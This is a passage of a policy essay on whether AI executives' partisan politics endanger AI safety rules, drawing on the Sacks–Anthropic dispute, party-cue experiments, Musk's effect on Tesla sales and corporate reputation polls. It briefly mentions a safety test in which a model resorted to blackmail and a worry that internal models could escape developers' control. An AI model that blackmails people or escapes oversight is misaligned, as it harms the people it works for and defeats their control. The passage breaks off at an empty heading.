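David Sacks and other critics of Anthropic also connect safety rules with one side of politics, but they think the association is deserved. In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published a talk, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature." Clark asked the public to force AI companies to disclose more, and said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things." Sacks answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

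In Sacks's account, frightening claims about AI create demand for rules, and the company that raised the alarm ends up with fewer competitors because startups can't afford the lawyers and testers needed to comply. He also tied this strategy to a party, accusing Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California," according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He was arguing with Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor who had called Anthropic one of the good guys, and he treated Hoffman's praise as proof of the company's political allegiance. If Sacks is right, a Republican who repeals such a law is removing an advantage that a company won through its political allies.

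Anthropic has given these critics some material. A member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of an exercise in which a model resorted to blackmail was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people." Skeptical listeners already suspect this kind of selection, although choosing a vivid test does not make its result false.

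Clark called the attack "perplexing," The Decoder reported. Anthropic's chief executive replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), writing that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics." He said that Anthropic had hired from both parties, preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and counted startups among its most important customers. His best evidence against the charge of capture was that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, an exemption Anthropic had supported and proposed in an early form.

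That answers the complaint about startups fairly well, at least for SB 53, but leaves open whether the law favors Anthropic over its large rivals. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety protocols, and Anthropic had been publishing its own since 2023, so complying would require little new work. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has interests of his own, and 404 Media found the charge less compelling from people who had gained influence over AI regulation by working for the president.

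The dispute returned in September 2026, after Amodei called for leading developers to slow down together. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Trump held a similar view by then, and Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, described him as dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering.

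In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier models. Sacks objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His worry is reasonable because a fixed threshold catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. But he also said some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," so he was objecting to the bill's reach rather than to having such rules.

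Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it was much weaker than the bipartisan House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and that it read like business interests winning out over safety. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text turned existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised revisions. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives doesn't depend on supporting Trump, and a company could lose its credibility on safety even if it had no party label.

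### Three mechanisms

These arguments conflate three ways an executive's politics could harm a rule, each of which should have different observable effects. Voters may follow their party's cues, politicians may attack a cause to punish an opponent who supports it, and people may distrust evidence because of who presents it.

| Mechanism | What should happen if it is at work | What would count against it |
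| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters copy party cues | The partisan gap on a rule widens once people learn which side supports it | Voters know who supports the rule and the gap stays the same |
| Politicians punish an opponent's cause | Lawmakers turn on the rule while their own voters still like it, and ease off if the company makes peace | Lawmakers treat similar rules alike, whoever sponsors them |
| Evidence loses credibility | A finding persuades fewer people when it comes from a partisan company than from a neutral body | The same finding persuades equally well from either source |

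Experiments can test the first and third by changing only the name attached to a policy or finding. Punishment is harder to isolate, because lawmakers who dislike a rule's cost will vote the same way as those who dislike its sponsor. The best test compares similar rules with different sponsors. Republicans who rejected a duty in Anthropic's bill but accepted the same duty in Obernolte's would probably be reacting to the company.

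The remedies also differ. Supporters in both parties could counter a party cue, and a company could try to end its punishment by staying out of elections. The obvious remedy for lost credibility is to have someone else do the testing, but outside testers may face the same doubts. Constantin reported that in September Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

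## The case that executives' politics matter little or can help

Keeping executives out of politics would protect safety rules only if their involvement endangers those rules. Some people think the parties will divide over AI no matter whom the executives support. Others think AI divides each party internally, so the rules can't stay associated with one party for long. A third group wants a partisan fight over AI because it expects the side that favors regulation to win.

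### A split that was coming anyway

Some effective altruists say their movement contradicts itself, because many members expect AI to change almost every part of life yet hope that careful wording can keep it out of party politics. American parties have long fought over how much government should regulate business, and AI regulation fits that fight regardless of executives' politics. They argue that AI's boosters have already sided with the right, so opposition will gather on the left, where distrust of big business is common, and another movement will overtake safety advocates who don't join.

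That prediction dates from early 2025. Others in the same debate thought people who lose work to AI would naturally turn to organized labor. In June 2026, tech workers and unions launched Guardrails Alliance with $5 million to counter more than $100 million in industry money, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026).

In another version of the argument, obscure issues escape party conflict. Once voters care about AI, candidates want to distinguish themselves from their opponents, and a two-party system with partisan primaries turns those differences into party positions. Some people who reason this way expect AI safety to become partisan by 2028 if the technology keeps improving. They think advocates' choices have had little effect on this, and by the same logic an executive's donations would matter little too.

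They conclude that supporters of safety rules should delay public attention for as long as possible and meanwhile pass bills through "Secret Congress," a nickname for bipartisan lawmaking that succeeds because hardly anyone is watching. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's House bill is their main example of what both parties can still accept.

Quiet work by small groups of specialists has produced most of the concrete progress on worst-case AI risks, according to *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. The examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips. But company policies are among the easiest rules to undo, and a US administration can loosen export controls without a vote in Congress. lukeprog also thinks a lack of political will is the greatest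 barrier to reducing the risks, and wants people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to argue that loudly.

Anton Leicht favors working through officials too, though he doubts that AI safety will become a mass issue. He told the podcast ChinaTalk before the midterms that few AI accidents would be bad enough to move the public without already being catastrophic. He also expects public pressure to produce poor rules. Politicians can easily restrict the models that companies release, but he worries most about models used only inside companies, which could be stolen or escape their developers' control. Making release harder could push companies to keep more of their AI in-house, where those dangers are.

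Officials working quietly can also overreact to whatever happened to frighten them. The Trump administration had opposed regulation, but it intervened in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model showed strong hacking abilities. Leicht says the Treasury got involved because banks came to it with their fears. The resulting policy gives defenders early access to a model so they can fix their software before everyone else gets the model. Early access would help much less with a model that could design new pathogens, because nobody could make and stockpile vaccines against all of them in time.

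Executives also may not have started the partisan split over AI safety. Safety advocates took technical proposals to the people in power, who at the time were Democrats. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Some advocates believe that the order alone turned Republicans against an issue on which they had been fairly neutral. The timing supports this view, since on July 8, 2024, five days before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, the Republican platform committee approved a promise to repeal the order.

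Most of the donations therefore came too late to have started Republican opposition, but they could still have deepened it. Company leaders were also involved earlier, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced voluntary safety commitments at Biden's White House in July 2023.

The partisan split also does not seem to have been inevitable. Biden's order needed no Republican votes, and some advocates thought their colleagues should have backed only bills with sponsors from both parties. If that would have kept Republicans neutral, the split depended on a choice, though not one made by a company head. Republican opposition may also be weak. One advocate who met Republican congressional staff in 2025 found them open to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and waiting to learn the administration's position.

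The 2026 campaign is the best evidence that AI need not become a partisan issue. Gage reports that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, yet the parties did not divide neatly over AI. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda ahead of 2028* (2026).

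Those who expect a split by 2028 can reply that the parties need more time to take opposing sides. But the more immediate problem with their advice to pass bills quietly is that so many voters are already paying attention. Leicht himself expected both parties to enter 2027 believing they had to do something about AI before the next election.

### An issue that cuts through both parties

The political scientist Kyle Saunders argued in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* (May 2026) that attitudes to AI cut across the line that currently separates the parties, leaving each party with two camps. In 1960 that line was mainly economic. By 2024 it ran between educated, socially liberal Democrats and populist, socially conservative Republicans, and education predicted a voter's side better than income, race or religion did.

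| | Wary of AI | Enthusiastic about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, several labor unions | Reid Hoffman, Gavin Newsom, Ritchie Torres, Alex Bores |
| Republicans | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn | JD Vance, David Sacks, Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk |

The camps wary of AI in each party make similar complaints about corporate power, surveillance and lost jobs. An executive who wins over one party's leaders will still face critics in that party and can find sympathizers in the other. If the camps keep their present strength, an executive's choice of party is weak evidence of whether that party will protect a safety rule.

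Opponents of federal preemption have benefited from this division. CNBC reported that Republican leaders in Congress have tried and failed several times to override state AI laws. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs House Democrats' commission on AI, told the network there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing." House Majority Leader Steve Scalise still said that overriding state laws would be the foundation of anything Republicans did.

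Republican voters may also be hard to win over to deregulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports a survey of almost 6,200 people from a national sample and from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Trump voters in the Republican states were more likely to support candidates who would protect children from AI, and less likely to support candidates who wanted to preempt state regulation. If they vote that way, a Republican lawmaker who follows a donor's wishes on AI could lose supporters at home.

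The institute is not neutral, since it writes of Republican leaders trying to "jam" preemption into must-pass bills. People asked about imaginary candidates also don't have to weigh AI against immigration or taxes, the way voters do in a real election. Someone who wants to keep chatbots away from children may have no opinion about testing whether models can help build weapons.

Saunders's map has a similar limitation, because people can be enthusiastic about AI and still support safety rules. The map puts Bores among the enthusiasts, partly because of a bill to create an AI dividend, but he also wrote New York's safety law. Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. Musk, one of the Republican enthusiasts, endorsed SB 1047.

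The wary camps also want different remedies. Lina Khan, a wary Democrat who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, used antitrust law against mergers. Hawley has focused on online platforms' legal protections and on banning TikTok. Their coalition can stop a preemption bill because its members need only vote no, but they would have to agree on what a safety law should do in order to write one or defend it from repeal.

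Saunders's theory gives the best reason to doubt that the cross-cutting pattern will last. One standard account holds that American party leaders took opposing positions on race after 1964 and their voters followed. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz have argued that much of the change came from voters moving to the party that matched their existing views, once its leaders had made their positions clear. If the first account is right, voters will follow their party's leaders on AI, and if the second is right, they will choose the party that matches their views on technology and regulation, regardless of who runs policy at the moment. Under both accounts, AI becomes a partisan issue once the parties take clear and different positions on it.

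Trump has already taken a clear position. Saunders describes the map only as a snapshot of politicians, donors and activists, and warns that it may not describe voters. Republican enthusiasts also have an advantage over the other camps because their donors work together and have direct access to the president, so they can set the party's policy while many other Republicans disagree. The governing camp could give a rule a party label even if neither party is united behind that camp.

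### A party fight worth having

A 2019 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *X-risk dollars → Andrew Yang?*, contains an early argument for welcoming partisanship. The participants debated whether donors worried about AI should support Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate who took the risks seriously. One feared that AI safety would become part of the routine fighting between Republicans and Democrats, and another cited climate change as a precedent.

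In a reply, a forum user disputed that this would be so bad. The user was probably kbog, who was rating the 2020 candidates and had criticized a Vox op-ed on bipartisanship the year before (kbog (2018), in *Response to a Dylan Matthews article on Vox about bipartisanship*). The user wrote that "a bipartisan idea is more agreeable, but also more likely to be ignored," and pointed out that much major policy has come from partisan efforts. A party that adopts a cause brings it many new supporters and can pass large laws when it has a majority. In opposition, it can still win smaller administrative changes, while private donors keep the work going, as they have on abortion and the environment.

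The reply accepts that neutrality is better, all else being equal, but argues that the advantage is too uncertain to justify staying out of politics. Yang also wanted a second official to approve any nuclear strike, and the reply suggests that people wouldn't refuse to support that for fear of making it partisan. kbog suspected that people's dislike of political drama in their own lives was shaping their strategy.

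One party can pass a law that lasts. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without any Republican votes and survived a Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017. But by then millions of people had health insurance through the law and stood to lose it. A rule that makes a few companies report test results has no comparable group of beneficiaries, so repealing it would probably cause less protest.

The choice between a bipartisan and a party-line bill depends on both the chance of passing and the chance of lasting. As an invented example, suppose a bipartisan bill has a 10 percent chance of passing and, once passed, a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years, while a party-line bill has a 30 percent chance of passing and a 50 percent chance of lasting that long. The chance of both passing and lasting ten years is then 9 percent for the bipartisan bill and 15 percent for the party-line bill. The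 party fight is worth having in this example, even though it makes the law much more fragile. If the bipartisan bill's chance of passing rose to 20 percent, it would be the better choice, at 18 percent.

The figures leave out any harm that a party fight does to later bills. They also show why the argument was easier to make in 2019, when Congress paid little attention to AI safety and a neutral proposal could easily fail. In 2026 a bipartisan House bill exists, so supporters of a party fight have to show that the fight would achieve more than the bill could.

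Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, the two groups that Gage calls AI populists, are now testing a strategy of this kind. Leading the Future had modeled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in the 2024 elections. The populist groups want candidates to fear the industry's support more than its opposition, so one of their aims is to make candidates who accept the industry's money lose more votes than the money can win them.

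Guardrails Alliance chose its first general-election targets based on who funded them. It planned to spend $1.2 million against Republicans Aaron Flint and Jay Feely and Democrat Jimmy Gomez, all of whom had Leading the Future's support (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). A related group, Guardrails Action, warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

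An executive's hostility can help a safety rule's defenders. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that Bores was not close to being the frontrunner in his race when Leading the Future made him its first target, and that this gave his campaign a boost. Bores told voters that the industry was attacking him because he would stand up to it. He still lost, but the attack made a state safety law far better known than it would otherwise have been. Sledge reported that by late October 2026 the industry's super PACs were changing their tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

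Tomorrow Together is more openly a Democratic project. In October it entered Senate races, spending $2.5 million on ads against Republicans Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). ABC News reported that it spent a total of $6.5 million on the midterms and afterward announced $1.1 million for research on how to talk to voters about AI. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty said AI was a "jump ball" when the campaign began because voters didn't know which party to trust. He thinks Trump's opposition to regulation has since given Democrats the lead.

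The strategy depends on Democrats owning the issue, meaning that voters trust them more than Republicans to handle it. This can work even if both parties' voters want the same rules. At the Democratic conference where Tomorrow Together announced its research, the data analyst David Shor said that AI was a rare issue on which both parties' voters embrace regulation. On the theory behind the strategy, a Republican majority might leave a popular rule alone because repealing it would give Democrats an issue for the next election.

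Making industry money a political liability can conflict with making AI regulation a Democratic issue, though. If Republicans also refused the money and supported safety rules, the rules would be more likely to last, but Democrats would lose the contrast that Flaherty describes. A group that wants Democrats to keep that advantage has little reason to help Republicans who favor regulation. Public First, by contrast, wants both parties to be identified with the issue.

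Some Democrats also doubt that attacking the industry wins votes. Saunders discusses a report in which Dave Vorland of the Chamber of Progress, an industry-backed center-left group, argues that the Biden administration's hard line on technology companies lost the party support. Vorland cites a November 2025 poll by Shor, in which seven of the largest technology companies had an average net favorability of +34 points while "Big Tech" had –2. The midterms went against Vorland's prediction, and all 11 of the populist groups' targets lost. But Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also traces much of voters' anger to data centers, and people who object to a data center nearby may not care about reporting rules for frontier developers.

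The most serious problem is that Democrats may be unable or unwilling to pass safety rules. Until January 2029 they need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to enact a federal safety law. Democrats also still welcome industry money. *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (Axios, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who have all said that AI needs regulation. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that members of the commission preparing the party's policy had received outsized support from industry groups. Republicans could come to oppose safety rules as Democratic policy before Democrats have passed any.

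The table sets these three views beside the view that partisan executives endanger safety rules.

| View | Voters | Lawmakers | Repeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan executives endanger the rules | The partisan gap widens when people learn which side an executive supports | Lawmakers turn against rules that an opponent's ally sponsors | Rules with a partisan sponsor fall sooner than similar rules without one |
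| AI will become partisan anyway | The gap widens as attention to AI grows, whatever executives do | The parties split over prominent bills but still agree on obscure ones | Prominent rules are at risk when power changes hands, and obscure ones mostly survive |
| AI cuts across the parties | The gap stays small, with disagreement inside each party | Members of both parties vote on each side | A change of party makes little difference |
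| One party should own the issue | Both parties' voters want rules, but more of them trust Democrats on AI | Democrats pass rules, and Republicans who oppose them lose votes | Republicans leave popular rules in place for fear of losing elections |

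## Do business leaders' politics change what voters want?

If partisan executives endanger safety rules by dividing voters, telling people which side an executive supports should widen the partisan gap in support for a rule. No published experiment seems to test this for the head of an AI company. The nearest evidence is about party leaders and executives in other industries. Researchers have measured party leaders' influence on public opinion many times, but they have studied executives less, and mostly for their effect on customers.

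### How far voters follow their party

*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) found that party cues had very large effects. In the first of its four studies, students read what looked like a newspaper report on a proposed state welfare program. One version of the program offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, along with medical insurance, food stamps and job training. The other offered $250 a month and little else. No existing program was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. Half the students read that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the program, and the other half read the reverse. All the students then rated the program from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor).

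The 72 students whose answers counted followed their parties. Liberals rated the program 5.46 on average if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 if Republicans supported it and 2.69 if Republicans opposed it. The next two studies, of 54 liberals and 28 conservatives, added groups who read about the programs without learning any party's position.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Generous program | Harsh program |
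| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals, no party named | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals, told that Republicans back the generous program or Democrats the harsh one | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives, no party named | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Conservatives, told that Republicans back the generous program and Democrats the harsh one | 5.00 | 3.57 |

Students preferred the welfare program that fitted their ideology when no party was named, but liberals and conservatives both reversed their preference when the programs carried party names. Liberals who knew a lot about welfare shifted their views as much as those who knew little. In the first study, students rated the influence of the proposal's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, and that of typical party members' beliefs at only 3.25.

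These were small groups of students, and Cohen picked them for their strong political views. The reports also quoted politicians making their case, so some students may have been responding to the arguments. When Cohen removed the quotations in a further test with 29 liberals, learning that Democrats opposed the generous program still lowered its rating, from 5.20 to 4.07. The party's position alone had an effect, but that drop is about half the size of the differences in the first study.

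BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology* describes an experiment that the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope published in 2019. Donald Trump took both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as abortion, guns and the minimum wage during his first campaign, so Barber and Pope could truthfully attribute either to him. Some people read that he supported raising the minimum wage above $10 an hour before giving their own view. Others read a conservative statement of his, and a control group answered without hearing about him. Trump's supporters moved toward whichever position they were told he held. According to *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking*, which builds on that experiment, Barber and Pope also found an effect among Democrats who heard Barack Obama's position, though the evidence of an effect was stronger for Trump.

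Voters can still be persuaded by arguments against their party leader's position, even though both experiments suggest they will accept almost anything from their own side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some people read a message that contradicted the position of their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, and were told what that position was. The leader's position moved opinions, often by more than the message did, but the message moved people just as much whether or not they knew their leader disagreed with it. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis and confirmed the result.

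In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand describes cues and arguments as separate pieces of evidence that people combine. Suppose that 60 percent of a party's supporters favor a testing rule, that their leader's opposition lowers support by 10 points, and that a good argument for the rule raises it by 4. If loyalty made people ignore the argument, support would end at 50 percent. If they weigh the two separately, it ends at 54 percent, still 6 points lower than it started. If the argument also adds 4 points among the other party's supporters, it doesn't change the gap between the parties.

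The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest. Cohen, like Barber and Pope, measured how far a cue shifts people's views. Tappin and his colleagues also found that cues shift views, and then tested whether a cue weakens an opposing argument. The studies do differ over content, since Cohen concluded that party labels left a policy's details with no influence. But his students read a description of a program, while Tappin's participants read messages written to persuade. Cohen's cue also showed a nearly unanimous party position and included quotations from politicians, while the leaders in Tappin's study gave no reasons for their positions.

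Cohen's figures show that the programs' details also had some effect. When Republicans were the supporters, students of both ideologies rated the generous program above the harsh one, at 4.94 against 3.70. When Democrats were the supporters, the harsh program did somewhat better. A party was more persuasive when it backed something its critics would not have expected. If the same is true of company heads, a Republican donor who calls for regulation of their own industry might persuade more people than someone who always calls for regulation.

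Cohen expected party cues to have the most influence when a policy is ambiguous and the party seems relevant to it. A rule about testing AI models for dangerous abilities is ambiguous to most voters. Explaining it clearly may help, since NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports experiments by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague in which clear policy information made people less likely to follow party cues, while urging them to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. Whether a party seems relevant to AI safety depends on whether voters already think of it as a party matter, and a company head's donations could contribute to that.

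### Tim Cook and the Indiana law

Voters may feel that they belong to the same group as a party leader, but few feel that way about the head of a company. A company's visible involvement can even weaken a party's influence on its supporters' views. In four experiments, people on average followed their party less when they read hints that special interests had shaped its position, though one of the four didn't fit this pattern.

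The best-known test of an executive's influence concerns Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, who publicly opposed Indiana's Religious Freedom Restoration Act in 2015. Critics said the law would let businesses discriminate against gay people. The business school professors Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel asked people for their views on the law. Some of them first read a statement that it might allow discrimination. Different versions attributed the statement to Cook, another chief executive, a mayor or nobody in particular.

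Reading about Cook's opposition to the law reduced support for it, according to *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* (Poliquin and Hou, 2023). The paper also reports that chief executives' support for action on climate change had no effect in Chatterji and Toffel's research. Chatterji's descriptions of the results seem to conflict. In strategy+business' *The CEO as Activist*, he said that chief executives can influence public opinion, potentially as much as prominent politicians can. But in Duke Today's *News Tip* (2016), he suggested that their activism might not be "about moving the needle on how people think," and might instead rally supporters who then get excited about buying the companies' products.

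Both descriptions could be right if the warning about discrimination was mainly what persuaded people, and Cook helped by getting them to hear it. In that case, an executive's arguments would matter more than the executive's identity. It would also explain the climate result, because most Americans had already heard the arguments about climate change many times. AI safety rules are more like the Indiana law, since few people have heard the case for or against them. But Chatterji and Toffel didn't test whether the effect changed when Cook was described as a Democratic or a Republican donor, so their experiment shows only that an executive can help change support for a law, not that the executive's party makes a difference.

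In spring 2023, Poliquin and Hou surveyed 514 elected officials from US counties, townships and municipalities. Half read that the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives from companies such as Walmart and Bank of America, wanted a national registry of police misconduct and stricter standards for "no-knock" warrants. The message did not change how much the officials supported those policies, even though the survey was large enough to detect a small effect.

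In a second experiment, the same officials imagined that a large company was choosing where to open a facility and that its chief executive wanted to meet them. Half also read that the executive had taken positions on social issues that most people in the official's community found objectionable. Those officials were much less willing to meet the executive, even privately, or to publicly argue for the facility.

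The officials were ready to shun an executive, but the experiment did not test whether they would also turn against a policy that the executive favored. In the real cases that Poliquin and Hou cite, states penalized a company but did not repeal an unrelated rule because the company liked it. After Disney's chief executive opposed a Florida education law, the state took away special governing powers that the company had held for decades. Georgia removed a tax break on jet fuel from a bill after Delta ended a discount for members of the National Rifle Association. An AI company that angers a president could likewise lose contracts, as Anthropic did, without any voter or lawmaker changing their mind about model testing.

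### Musk and the price of an opinion

Public evidence about executives' politics concerns three outcomes: people's opinion of the leader, their willingness to buy from the company, and their support for a rule. The first two are easier to measure and often move together, but support for a rule may not move with them.

Elon Musk is the clearest case of a business leader whom voters have come to view along party lines. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28 percent in August 2021 to 92 percent in March 2025, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30 to 75 percent. The partisan gap in positive views grew from 9 points to 71.

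*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025), which cites those polls, estimates how the change affected Tesla. It compares monthly new-car registrations across US counties from March 2020 to April 2025, and measures each county's politics by how it voted in the last two presidential elections. It dates the start of the effect to October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter.

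Democratic counties had been buying more Teslas than Republican ones. Until October 2022, the gap in monthly sales between a wholly Democratic county and a wholly Republican one grew each month by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 vehicles on the road. After that, it shrank by about 0.05 a month. If the earlier trend had continued, Tesla would have sold about 1.02 million more cars by April 2025.

A second method compares sales of Teslas with sales of other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties, instead of extending a straight line, so a general change in Democrats' taste for electric cars cancels out. A Democrat who switches from a Tesla to a rival's car lowers one count and raises the other, so the difference is twice the number of lost Teslas, and Gillingham and colleagues halved it. They estimated a loss of 1.26 million cars this way. The two estimates equal 67 and 83 percent of the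 Teslas Americans actually bought in those two and a half years.

Industry analysts doubted the size of the effect, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla's best year in the United States was 2023, when it sold about 671,000 cars, and the estimated lost sales equal nearly two more years at that level. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced the extra cars. The estimates also assume that Musk's politics had no effect on Republican buyers, an assumption that several surveys support. The second method would overstate Musk's effect if Democrats had other reasons to move to rival brands faster than Republicans did, such as new models that suited them better. But sales turned at about the time and in the places you would expect if Musk's politics were the cause, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

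The most useful result for safety rules is that sales of other electric and hybrid cars rose by about 98 for every 100 Tesla sales lost. Democrats came to dislike Musk and stopped buying Teslas, but they did not give up on that kind of car. Voters could likewise dislike an AI executive and switch to another chatbot while still wanting the same safety rule.

Gillingham and colleagues measured car registrations, not opinions about policy, so their study doesn't show that Musk's politics changed what voters want. It does show that a rule can become harder to meet without losing public support. California requires carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles, and many of the cars that buyers chose over Teslas were hybrids that don't count toward the target. The researchers estimate that without Musk's politics, the state would have been on track to meet its 2026 target of 35 percent.

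Musk's case is also extreme, because he attacked the party that most of his customers supported. Activism that suits a company's customers can help the company. Chatterji and Toffel found that Cook's stand could make people more inclined to buy Apple's products, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Activism* (2018). *Strategic CEO activism in polarized markets* finds that store visits rose by 3 percent in Democratic counties after chief executives made social statements, and did not fall significantly in Republican ones. The damage to a company's reputation may also fade, as Tesla was among the companies whose reputations improved most in 2026, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

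### Why OpenAI and Anthropic differ

The same poll has the best available comparison of AI companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, Axios (2026) reported on May 19. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said of the AI companies that "with the exception of Anthropic, they've all shifted to the right."

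These gaps are measured in points on a reputation score that combines ratings of matters such as trust, character and the direction of the business, although The Washington Times (2026) reported OpenAI's 2024 gap in percentage points. A 12-point gap doesn't mean that the share of Republicans who like OpenAI is 12 percentage points higher than the share of Democrats who do. Harris also changed the formula in 2026, dropping questions about values, innovation and good causes. Overall scores moved by only 0.1 points on average, but the change may have affected Democrats' and Republicans' scores differently.

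More importantly, Anthropic's 1-point gap mostly reflects opinion from when the president's advisers had criticized the company but he had not yet tried to shut it out of government. According to Axios (2026), Harris surveyed 18,523 adults for the company ratings between February 13 and March 3, 2026. The conflict became front-page news on February 27, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, so 14 of the 19 days of fieldwork came before the order. Dario Amodei's memo about not having flattered Trump leaked only as the fieldwork was ending.

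Each company's sample is also modest, at about 325 people, all of whom said they knew the company. Assuming 130 Republicans, 130 Democrats and a standard deviation of 20 points in individual scores, the margin of error on a company's party gap would be about 5 points either way. OpenAI's gap would still be clear, but Anthropic's could be zero or several points in either direction.

Republicans came to rate OpenAI much higher than Democrats did after Sam Altman had courted Trump and Greg Brockman had helped to fund Trump's super PAC. People who think that partisan executives endanger the rules can cite this as evidence. But the gap also widened for companies whose leaders did very different things. Musk, for example, spent money on Republican campaigns, while Jensen Huang praised the president. Trump's support for the whole industry would explain that pattern better than any one executive's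 donations, and would fit the view that AI will become partisan whatever executives do.

Anthropic fits neither account neatly. If an executive's politics gave a company a partisan label, Democrats should have preferred Anthropic, whose head compared Trump to a feudal warlord. If the whole industry was drifting toward Republicans regardless, Anthropic should have drifted too. Both effects could have occurred and cancelled out, since a general shift of 10 points toward Republicans and a 10-point reaction in Anthropic's favor among Democrats would leave no gap. An earlier score for Anthropic might have shown whether this happened, but the 2026 poll was the first to include the company.

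The simplest explanation is that many people had no impression of the company's politics. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), conducted more than three months after Trump's order, 90 percent of adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51 percent had heard of Claude. Recognizing a product's name requires much less knowledge than knowing whom its maker's chief executive voted for.

Anthropic's ranking gives some support to the view that AI is not a partisan issue. It placed 15th of the 100 companies, against OpenAI's 68th, so the AI company best known for supporting safety rules was well regarded by the people in both parties who knew it. Democratic strategists who want AI to be their party's issue would point to separate Harris surveys in April and May, in which 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats.

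These scores don't measure what people want the law to do. A Republican who admires OpenAI might think the company needs no testing rule, or might accept one because OpenAI supports it. Distrust of OpenAI might lead a Democrat to want stricter rules, or to suspect any rule the company helped write.

### The missing experiment

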